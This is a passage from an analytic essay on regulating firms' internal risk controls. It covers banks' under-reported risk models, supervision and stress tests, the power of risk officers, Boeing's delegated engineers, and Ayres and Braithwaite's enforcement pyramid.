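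Banks may have underestimated defaults without committing fraud. They didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans moved to the new system. The problem was worst in new lending. In 2009, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. A loan officer may leave out a doubt about a company's managers, or a bank may make more of the kinds of loans whose risk its model underestimates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it.

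Supervisors had approved every one of these models, but under-reporting on this scale is hard to detect by looking at a single bank. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers whose true average chance of default is 0.38 per cent a year, and it reports a figure that is a quarter too low. It then predicts 2.85 defaults a year, when the true average is 3.8. If four borrowers default, the supervisor can't prove much, because four or more would default in about one year in three even if the bank's figure were correct. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so the bank can blame a high number on the economy.

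Supervisors can learn more by comparing different banks' risk estimates. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loans. The figures below come from their 2014 working paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, which covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the middle estimate for the same loan, and another's were 69 per cent above it. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate.

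The pattern also appeared when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. Optimism at low-capital banks therefore seems unlikely to explain it, since a bank's optimism shouldn't change from one quarter to the next with its capital ratio. The bias was stronger for large loans, where it saved more capital, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that those banks were leaving out information they used when setting prices.

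This study shows whose estimates were low, but not whose were correct. Plosser and Santos warn that if supervisors start to punish banks for being far from the middle, each bank may report what it expects the others to report. The supervisor would then see close agreement but learn nothing about the borrower.

Trading losses allow a more direct check, because the result is known the next day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions, the days when losses exceeded a bank's own risk estimate, at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. UBS had 25 in one quarter.

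A market crash would explain much of that, so Begley and colleagues controlled for conditions affecting all banks in each quarter and for lasting differences between banks. They found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the overall average of 0.54. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need reliable risk figures.

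The backtest itself may have made this worse. A fifth exception adds 0.40 to the multiplier and brings extra scrutiny, while a sixth adds only 0.10 more. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone therefore has less to lose from one more exception than a bank about to enter it. Begley and colleagues found that banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. They argue that model quality is unlikely to change suddenly at that threshold. With only 16 banks in the sample, few quarters can have fallen close to the threshold, so the size of this jump is less certain than the link with capital.

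The interest rates suggest that banks measured risk better than their reports implied, and none of these studies shows that they measured it badly. An auditor should therefore compare the risk figure a bank gives its supervisor with the one it uses to set interest rates, and ask about any borrower that the bank reports as safe but charges as if it were risky.

### What closer supervision achieves

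Besides counting exceptions, supervisors meet managers, read internal reports and tell the bank to fix weaknesses. It is hard to measure whether this helps, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them most.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) gets around this by matching the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere that were not among the largest in their own district. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, divides the country into 12 districts, and its supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each. A medium-sized bank can be among the largest in a rural district but would not be in New York.

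Bad loans were a 15 to 25 per cent smaller share of lending at the banks with more supervision. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 per cent more supervisory hours went with earnings that were 9 to 10 per cent less volatile, which made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The difference was larger in downturns, and the closely supervised banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. Being the biggest bank in a district might itself make a bank safer, for example by giving it loyal customers, and matching can't completely rule this out.

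This is good evidence that supervision makes banks' portfolios safer, but not that it makes banks better at managing their own risk. Hirtle and colleagues say their method can't show how supervision works. It may give risk managers more influence or lead the bank to invest in better data, but supervisors may also just persuade the bank not to make its worst loans. The closely supervised banks set aside money for bad loans more cautiously, which could reflect better judgement or pressure from the supervisor.

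Hirtle and colleagues cite two more revealing studies, which looked at what happened when supervisory offices closed. Both found that nearby banks became riskier and less profitable. If supervisors had given the banks a lasting ability to manage risk, that ability should have survived the closures, at least for a while. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to have depended on the supervisors' presence.

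### Stress tests and the floor on capital

After the financial crisis, regulators relied less on banks' own figures. In a stress test, supervisors imagine a severe recession and estimate how much each bank would lose. The Federal Reserve uses its own models for this, so a large bank can't lower its estimated loss by adjusting the model it uses internally.

But the bank then has a reason to study the Federal Reserve's model instead of its own risks, and it may abandon a better model to match the official one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Federal Reserve is eliminating diversity in how banks manage risk and exposing the whole system to any risks the Federal Reserve's models miss. This objection is serious because, when banks use different models, some may notice a danger that others miss.

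There is also some evidence for crowding in. Daniel Tarullo, who then led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, argued in 2016 that its stress testing programme had prompted large banks to significantly improve their information and risk management systems. He was describing the results of his own programme, so his view needs some independent support. He also credited supervisors' expectations of banks under the programme, including good data and careful planning. Banks had to do their own work to meet these expectations, but would not have needed to do any to receive an official loss estimate.

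Zhao (2023) analyses mathematically how much of its models a regulator should reveal. Publishing the models helps banks understand how their assets would perform in different conditions, but it also helps banks with undesirable assets adjust their reports to get a better result. Zhao concludes that the regulator should publish its models when its way of assessing banks is more likely to encourage manipulation, and keep them secret otherwise. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models and asking for comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Outsiders could then find its mistakes, but banks could also learn which assets' risks the models underestimate.

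The other main remedy is a floor on risk-weighted assets. Under reforms the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models must count these assets as at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula would give. Behn and colleagues see their results as support for such limits.

The effect depends on where the bank starts. Suppose the standard formula gives three banks a figure of 100 each:

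- Bank A's honest figure is 80, but it could get away with reporting 60. Without the floor, it would gain 20 by under-reporting. With the floor, it gains only 7.5.
- Bank B's honest figure is 50, and it has to count 72.5. A better model can't save it any capital. It could also replace its safe loans with riskier ones until its honest figure reached 72.5, without needing any more capital.
- Bank C's honest figure is 95. The floor doesn't affect its honest report, and it can still gain up to 22.5 by under-reporting.

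The floor thus limits the damage when a bank's model understates risk on purpose, but doesn't stop the bank from doing so. It also gives banks like B, whose loans really are safe, less incentive to model risk well. Such a bank may still want a good model for setting prices, but the capital rules no longer give it a reason to have one. A regulator who uses a floor therefore needs to keep auditing the models of banks whose own figures fall below it, or those models may slowly get worse while the capital figures look fine.

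### The financial crisis and after

Britain's Financial Services Authority relied on banks' internal controls more openly than most regulators. Before the crisis, it preferred broad principles to detailed rules and left firms to work out how to meet them. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes how politicians used this approach to help London compete with New York for business. That made it awkward for a supervisor to be strict. After the crisis, the authority stopped calling its approach "principles-based", but its rulebook kept the same character. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, now wanted supervisors to be "braver, intrusive" and to think ahead.

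Black's *Paradoxes and failures* (2012) examined four regulatory techniques that were fashionable before the crisis, including meta-regulation. In practice, regulators using them could be out of touch or indulgent, and could concentrate on systems and processes that were easy to audit. Relying on outsiders to help regulate could also create new weaknesses. Akinbami uses the British failures to show the problems that arise when firms are closely involved in regulating themselves.

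Black wants regulators to understand how organisations, technical tools and habits of thought change a technique once people start using it. In the studies of banks' models, for example, a risk estimate that was useful inside the bank became less reliable when it also determined the bank's capital. Black does not recommend a return to adversarial commands, and detailed rules did not do well in the crisis either.

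American supervisors have recently moved away from examining banks' processes. In the 1990s they had shifted from an annual review of each bank's loans towards judging how well it managed risk. In principles published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by procedures and documents. It had also announced a plan to cut its supervision staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

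The new principles might reduce ritualism, since a bank gains less from tidy paperwork if nobody asks for it. But weak risk management often appears in a bank's procedures before its losses. Between 2002 and 2006, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied had fewer exceptions than a correct model would produce, so an examiner who looked only at results would have found little to worry about. Fewer supervisors will also have less time for each bank, and evidence from the Federal Reserve's districts suggests that banks take more risk when supervisors spend less time on them.

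## Giving risk staff power inside the firm

Unlike supervisors, who only visit, a bank's own risk managers are there every day. Their power to stop anything depends on what happens when a trader or the head of a division disagrees with them. A regulator can influence this without reviewing loans itself, for instance by limiting who may dismiss risk staff or by requiring the bank to tell it when a manager ignores their advice.

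### A duty to report being overruled

Braithwaite wanted the second of these written into criminal law. If management rejected a recommendation from the compliance group, the group's director would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime. The agency would send more inspectors to companies that regularly overruled their own staff. If it prosecuted, it could put the director's report before the court and would know which insiders to subpoena. Braithwaite expected most managers to give in, because following the advice would usually hurt the company less than the investigation and bad publicity that followed a rejection.

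Braithwaite's example was Allied Chemical, which polluted the James River in Virginia with a pesticide called Kepone. Kepone earned the company $600,000 a year, and the pollution cost it almost $30 million, or about fifty years of profit from the pesticide. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have acted if a compliance group had told top management about the violations and threatened to report them. He was judging with hindsight, but the case does show how a middle manager can run a risk that nobody at the top would have accepted.

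The duty could also make compliance staff too powerful. Braithwaite admitted that managers might let a compliance director push them further than the rules were meant to go. The director could go to prison for staying silent but would face no penalty for being too cautious.

A more serious problem is that managers may stop sharing information with the compliance staff. A drug company executive told Braithwaite that employees were instructed to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing else. The compliance staff, however, could ask anyone anything and expect an answer, because the company told employees that these staff were "part of the same family". Braithwaite suspected that the executive was exaggerating the goodwill between compliance staff and other employees. Any goodwill will be harder to maintain if compliance staff must report to the government, because employees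 will then have a reason to treat them like government inspectors.

Suppose managers bring 100 problems a year to the compliance staff, and the company fixes 60 of them. With the reporting duty, it fixes 90 per cent of the problems the staff hear about. If managers now bring only 60 problems, the company fixes 54, fewer than before. The duty leads to more problems being fixed only if managers still bring at least 67.

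Braithwaite's answer was to keep the compliance group's routine reports confidential as long as the company followed the group's advice. A manager who admitted a problem and fixed it would have nothing to fear from the duty. Inspectors could still prosecute violations they found themselves, and a court could still order the company to hand over its reports. This is a sensible compromise, but a manager can't know what the compliance staff will demand until he has told them about the problem. The staff therefore also need the right to enter any workplace and look at any data, so they depend less on what managers choose to tell them.

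Nobody has tested the whole scheme. Braithwaite's leading example of internal enforcement under government supervision was the quality assurance unit in drug-testing laboratories, but inspectors did not routinely ask what those units had found. Miners who examined coal mines before each shift regularly recorded serious violations for inspectors to read, though they surely left some out, and Braithwaite knew of no examiner prosecuted for doing so. A milder version would have the compliance director report to the board or to a committee of outside directors. Managers might confide more then, but board members answer to shareholders who may profit from a violation.

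### Rank, pay and dismissal

Who can overrule the risk staff matters as much as who is told when they are overruled. Suppose a medicine is in short supply and a large customer is threatening to switch to a competitor, so the marketing manager asks quality control to pass a batch that is almost good enough. In some American drug companies, the quality control director made a signed, written decision on every batch, and only the president could reverse it, also in writing. Losing the batch was a disaster for the marketing manager but a minor matter for the president, who had little reason to risk having personally approved a medicine that injured somebody.

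Braithwaite thought the same reasoning should apply in subsidiaries. A compliance officer's boss at headquarters, rather than the head of the local plant, should hire and fire the officer and set the officer's yearly bonus. He also suggested requiring companies to tell the agency when they dismissed a compliance director, and why. European data protection law has since gone further. It bars a company from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for doing the job, and it requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management.

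The table lists the measures a regulator is most likely to consider. None is hard to get around on its own.

| Measure | What it gives the risk staff | How managers can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A senior risk officer | A place in the room when the firm makes decisions | Appoint someone agreeable |
| Access to the board | A hearing above the manager who objects | Brief the directors first |
| Protection from dismissal | Less to lose by objecting | Cut the officer's budget, travel or staff |
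| A record of overruled advice | A named manager who is responsible | Persuade the staff to soften the advice before they write it down |
| A direct channel to the regulator | A way to raise a concern without permission | Keep the staff out of meetings where problems come up |

Braithwaite concluded from his interviews that drug companies kept two kinds of records, internal ones that showed clearly who was to blame and ones for outsiders that obscured it. Requiring a firm to record each time it overrules its risk staff, with a name and a reason, gives the regulator access to the first kind. One large Australian company was starting to do something similar by choice. An executive with an ethical dilemma would write it down and pass it up until it reached somebody who knew how the company had decided such cases before. New kinds of cases could go to the chief executive, and the decision came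 back in writing.

If a firm has no record of managers overruling risk staff, managers may always follow the advice, or staff may have learned not to give advice that managers will reject. An auditor can compare the first draft of a risk report with the final version and ask who wanted the changes.

### Real offices and symbolic ones

Parker's account of self-regulation explains why a firm needs risk staff at every stage, not just when it sets up its system. For example, an insurance company's agents might have been selling old people policies they don't need. After a newspaper story, the chief executive promises to stop it. This is commitment, and many firms go no further. The company then has to learn how to stop the sales, and may find that its bonuses reward them. Finally, it has to change its bonuses, training and complaint handling so that the new practice continues after the newspaper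 loses interest.

At each of these points, managers can do something useful or only appear to. For Parker, a "linchpin" of an appropriate response is already having people inside the firm whose job is to press the issue. These people also need allies outside the firm. Parker's ideal of "permeable" self-regulation brings together law, the company's own management and outside stakeholders. In the insurance company, a compliance officer could take a consumer group's complaints into a meeting where her own opinion would have carried little weight.

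The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, was less hopeful. The laws banned discrimination but were vague about what an employer had to do. Many employers set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed that they were taking the law seriously whether or not they changed whom they hired. Judges then began to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

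Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made a similar argument about corporate compliance programmes in 2003. American sentencing guidelines reduce a company's fine if it had an effective programme when the crime took place. But a court can check that a company has a compliance officer, a code and a training course more easily than it can tell whether they prevent crime. The company therefore has a reason to buy the cheapest programme that will satisfy a court, and Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct.

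Parker could reply that this is what happens when a firm stalls after the first stage. That is probably right, but it doesn't help an official tell the two kinds of office apart. Krawiec's argument suggests that regulators should give a firm no credit just for having an office. A regulator considering leniency should ask the firm for an example of a decision that the office changed, preferably an expensive one.

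### Risk officers at American banks

Banks have provided the best data on whether powerful risk staff make a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected information by hand from the annual filings of 72 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks. Together these held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts into an index:

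- whether the company had a chief risk officer or someone with an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

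The index mostly measures status. In 1994, 40 per cent of the companies had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. But in 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 per cent of the companies. Pay is a crude sign of power. Companies also disclose it only for their top five executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to assume that other risk officers earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive.

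Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk by the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the average company this was 4.7 per cent a day. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and higher profits. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with falls about 11 per cent smaller. Companies with a higher index also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the fact that the very largest banks held disproportionately many.

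A cautious bank may prefer both safe loans and strong risk managers, in which case the managers may not be the reason its loans are safe. The aftermath of Russia's 1998 financial crisis fits this explanation. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk staff the most, which they should have done if banks learned from their losses. Their index stayed lower than other banks' for years.

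To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture, and the link remained. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its average fall on bad days was about 13 per cent smaller the next year, or roughly 4.1 per cent instead of 4.7.

A change in a bank's attitude to risk could still explain the link. A new chief executive, for example, might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer at the same time. Dey and Smith (2016), in *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk*, found that the same index was significantly lower at banks with materialistic chief executives, so chief executives do seem to affect it. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that such changes in attitude could not explain the whole link, but said that the two explanations were very difficult to separate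 and that both probably mattered.

Regulators need to know what happens when the law forces banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate risk committee with an independent chair that met at least once a quarter. Rules under the act also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

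*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Risk, measured by how much share prices moved from day to day, fell in both groups after the act, but no further at the banks that had to create a committee. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold were also no safer than banks just below it.

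The result for chief risk officers looks worse, since forced appointments were associated with an increase in risk of about 23 per cent of the typical level. But only four banks had to make such an appointment, and risk had risen more during the crisis at the 19 comparison banks, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. This evidence is too weak to conclude that chief risk officers make banks riskier.

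According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, and attributed this to "moral licensing". Traders and executives may worry less about danger once someone else has the job of watching for it. If so, the risk officer would be crowding out their caution, much as an outside inspector can crowd out a firm's own efforts to manage risk.

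The two main studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how senior and well paid the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether the law had forced a bank to have one. A bank can fill a compulsory post with a junior person whom nobody listens to. *Risk governance*, a study of what the boards of large American banks did after regulators stepped in, found that banks performed significantly better when their boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept. That too is only an association, but it is another reason to regulate what risk staff can do instead of merely requiring firms to employ them.

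### What privacy officers said

Regulators can also raise the standing of risk staff without mentioning them in any rule. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers about what gave them influence. The previous detailed study, from 1994, found that companies neglected privacy because the law was ambiguous and the authorities rarely enforced it. By 2010 there were about 6,500 privacy professionals, some of them senior executives.

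Bamberger and Mulligan's own summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010) gives two legal reasons for the change. The Federal Trade Commission had started using its broad power against "unfair" and "deceptive" practices to police how companies handled personal data. States had passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked, which made carelessness expensive and embarrassing.

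A company that has to follow a fixed rule can pay a lawyer to write a consent form and then give the matter no more thought. If it has to avoid treating customers "unfairly", and an active regulator decides case by case what that means, it needs someone who can anticipate the regulator's next objection. Officers said they used this uncertainty to join discussions while engineers were still designing a product, whereas before they had often come in at the end to say no. Bamberger and Mulligan warned that a move towards detailed rules might reduce companies' need for such senior advocates.

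The law was also ambiguous in 1994, when companies ignored it, so ambiguity alone can't have raised privacy officers' standing. The difference was a regulator that might act. This may also explain why Edelman found that employers responded to vague laws by setting up offices for show. An employer could satisfy a judge by pointing to its equal opportunity office, but having a privacy officer was not enough for the commission if a company's customers felt deceived.

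Interviews like these can show how crowding in might work, but not how often it happens. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to people whom their peers had named as leaders in the industry, so they were unlikely to meet privacy officers whose companies ignored them. The officers also had an interest in the answer, because a law so uncertain that companies need expensive experts to interpret it benefits those experts. And an officer can gain a better title and a larger budget without the company collecting any less data.

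Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They also interviewed engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators, according to *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* (2016), a video from the privacy profession's association, IAPP, so the findings depend less on how privacy officers see themselves. *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2024) found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to focus on processes for showing compliance.

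Five countries are too few to settle the matter. Germany had also long required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and made that officer hard to dismiss, so job security could explain the German result as well as ambiguity could. A better test would compare companies that the Federal Trade Commission polices with similar ones outside its jurisdiction, before and after the agency became active. It would count both the privacy officers and the products they delayed or changed.

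### Boeing's delegated engineers

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case in which safety staff's formal authority did not help. Two of these planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Some of the people who certified the plane worked for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet its rules. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

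Boeing's engineers were doing part of the regulator's work, so this delegation was not meta-regulation. When they kept quiet, the FAA lost its own check as well as the company's. They were otherwise in much the same position as a bank's risk officer, because the company they were supposed to restrain paid their salaries.

In September 2020, the Democratic majority's staff on the US House transportation committee published a report that described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In the survey, 39 per cent of the delegated engineers who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities had also found signs of such pressure in 2019.

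The committee gave examples of information that did not reach the FAA. Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, a delay that Boeing itself considered catastrophic. At least four of the delegated engineers knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegated engineer agreed to this.

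Braithwaite's reporting duty might not have helped in these two examples, because it applies when management overrules staff who object, and nobody with delegated authority seems to have objected. To cover such cases, the duty would have to require staff to report certain facts, such as a test result that the company rates as catastrophic, whether or not anyone had objected.

Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and worth keeping. The FAA could not have hired enough specialists to replace the manufacturers' engineers. The MAX also had faults, such as its reliance on one sensor, that had little to do with whether the FAA or the manufacturer approved the design.

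In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tried to protect the employees who do the delegated work. It requires the FAA to approve each member of units like Boeing's and give them FAA advisers, and it prohibits company supervisors from interfering with their work. The law also adds meta-regulation by directing the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems. The FAA's rule gives existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply.

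The law also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the unit so that its members were less exposed to the managers whose work they checked. The panel considered this an improvement but thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide who loses their job in a downturn. Braithwaite had wanted compliance staff to control these decisions.

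In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations, including pressure on a member of the unit. According to the FAA, another employee had pushed this person to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had decided that it did not meet the standards. The FAA found out, but the whole fine was a small fraction of the price of one airliner. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025, and later that September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual planes, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

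## Responding when a firm's system fails

When a firm's risk system fails, the regulator has to choose how to respond, and its choice affects how the firm behaves next time. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can fine Boeing, take back work it has delegated to the company, or in theory stop it from making airliners.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that regulators rank their responses by severity and start with the mildest. In their example, which could suit workplace safety or nursing homes, an inspector first tries persuasion. If the firm does nothing, the agency sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. They draw this as a pyramid because the width of each layer shows how often the agency uses that response,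 and most cases should end at the bottom.

One reason to start with persuasion is that it takes fewer resources than prosecution. Inspectors who prosecute first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Another reason is that many managers want to do the right thing. Braithwaite and his colleagues watched nursing home inspections in places where the agency never prosecuted anyone, and managers still often agreed to expensive improvements. When asked why, they said it was the law or the inspector was right about what the residents needed. An inspector who treats such managers as cheats may lose their goodwill.

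Other managers will take advantage of a friendly inspector. Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War, thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5 per cent. These figures were one official's impression, but they illustrate why an agency that prefers persuasion still needs penalties.

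The agency moves up the pyramid when a firm refuses to fix the problem, and back down once the firm fixes it. Moving up has to make delay expensive, because a firm that can get the same deal in a year as it could today saves money by waiting. Higher penalties and more frequent inspections can cancel out that saving.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. It rises from self-regulation to enforced self-regulation, then to government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to government rules with automatic punishment. An industry that abuses its freedom to choose its own methods therefore loses that freedom. This threat works only if the government could write decent rules itself.

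The severe sanctions at the top have to be believable. If an agency's only power over a television station is to take it off the air, the public wouldn't accept that for a minor breach. The station knows this, so the agency in effect has no power over minor breaches. A harsh law can therefore result in weak regulation. The steps in between matter because the agency can use them.

Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian agencies and identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a bank but preferred to talk to it privately. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and suspect that these private talks work because the agencies have such power. But the study couldn't measure whether the agencies achieved their goals. An agency may leave a power unused because firms are behaving well or because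 it is afraid to use it.

Many agencies have to bluff. British water pollution inspectors could threaten only trivial fines, so they talked about the humiliation of appearing in court. Any company willing to go to court could have called the bluff.

An agency will find it hardest to bluff a firm that the public can't do without, such as a large bank or the only hospital in a region. It needs severe sanctions that keep the service running, such as stopping one activity, closing one site, or removing the managers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded E. F. Hutton and Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct and on the need to dismiss or demote the senior managers responsible. An agency that wants to threaten closure should first work out who would take over the firm's work, because the firm's lawyers will have considered the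 same question.

### A missing lock and a false record

An auditor visits the offshore platform from the earlier example and finds that workers have taken pump 3 apart without locking its switch. She has them make it safe immediately. Then she asks the firm to find out why the lock was missing, check the other pumps and report back within 30 days.

Suppose the firm reports that the night shift had run out of locks, that two other pumps had the same problem, and that it has changed how it orders equipment. The auditor should close the case. Fining the firm for the two extra pumps would discourage it from looking for related problems.

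But suppose the firm just sends her another copy of its procedure. The table shows how the agency might then move up the pyramid.

| Step | What the firm has done | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Left one pump unlocked | Asks for the cause and a check of the other pumps |
| Warning letter | Sent its procedure but no explanation | Sets a final date and states what will follow |
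| Fine | Missed the date | Fines the firm and makes it pay for extra audits |
| Prosecution | Faked a safety record on a manager's orders | Prosecutes the manager, and the firm if senior staff knew |
| Suspension | Failed to show which of its other records are true | Stops the work that depends on those records |
| Loss of licence | Faked more records after a suspension | Withdraws permission to operate |

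The false record turns up six months later. According to the maintenance log, a supervisor checked all twelve pumps on 3 May, but the helicopter company's passenger list shows he was on shore that day. This is worse than a missing lock because the agency relies on the firm's records for everything its auditors don't see, so the agency should skip the warning letter.

The agency still has to find out why the supervisor lied. The Australian miners who filled in their risk cards at home did so partly because managers gave them no time at work. If this supervisor had three platforms to cover, dismissing him would solve very little, and the agency should make the firm hire more supervisors. If the platform manager told him to fake the entry, the agency should prosecute the manager. In either case, an outside auditor should recheck a sample of the firm's other records at the firm's expense.

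The regulator's response should be much milder if the firm's internal audit found and reported the false entry. Otherwise firms will learn that it's dangerous to check their own records.

The firm also needs to know how it can return to ordinary audits. The agency might allow this after two unannounced visits in which the records match what the auditors find. It should forgive the firm but keep its file on the incident, since a second false record would mean something different from the first.

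Some failures are too dangerous for the agency to respond gently at first. If a gas leak could kill everyone on the platform, the agency should stop production before discussing the leak. A shutdown is near the top of the pyramid, but here it is a precaution, and the auditor can order it while still treating the managers as honest. Ayres and Braithwaite describe responsiveness as an attitude that allows many approaches, so they could accept this exception. But the exception shows that a single sequence of escalating responses is too simple, because the agency needs to make separate decisions about the danger of a fault and the firm's willingness to fix it.

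### Why cooperation can pay

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) explains why a firm that cares only about money might still cooperate. Scholz compared two air pollution cases in California. In one, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the scrubber that the law required. Scholz estimated that this cost the firm roughly $2 million a year, and he used 100 tons as an illustrative figure for the reduction in pollution. In the other, the two sides fought in court. The firm probably spent more than $3 million a year, and pollution fell by 75 tons at most.

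In Scholz's illustration, each side could gain by cheating. A firm that misled a trusting agency would spend only $1 million and remove only 50 tons. An agency that accepted the new process and then demanded the scrubber as well would get 125 tons, at a cost to the firm of $4 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

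Cooperation becomes possible when the agency and the firm expect to deal with each other again. Scholz recommends a "tit for tat" strategy, in which the agency is flexible at first, becomes strict after the firm evades the rules, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies.

Here is a simple example. A firm earns 3 in each period if it cooperates. If it evades, it earns 5 once and then 1 in every later period, because the agency is now strict. Let w be how much the firm values 1 unit of next period's earnings today. Then:

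- Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which equals 3/(1 − w).
- Evading is worth 5 + w + w² + …, which equals 5 + w/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good for the firm as evading when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, that is, when w is at least one half. If w is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and evading is worth 9. If w is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and evading about 5.7, so the firm evades. Scholz thought a w of 0.8 a year was reasonable for an average industrial company.

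In this example the agency never forgives. Under tit for tat, the firm can end the strict treatment by complying for one period. Suppose it earns nothing in that period, because it has to pay for precautions while still facing strict inspections. A firm with a w of 0.6 would get 7.5 by always cooperating but 7.8 by evading every other period. It would always cooperate only if w were at least two thirds. If the agency charged the firm enough that it lost 1 in the period when it returned to compliance, a w of one half would be enough again. This is a good reason to make the firm on the platform pay for its extra audits.

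The agency can also make cooperation more attractive. In another of Scholz's examples, a firm will cooperate only if it values the next period at least 0.67 times as much as the present one. If the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10 per cent cheaper, that threshold falls to 0.23. This supports letting firms write their own rules, because a firm that can choose its own methods could lose that freedom if it stopped cooperating.

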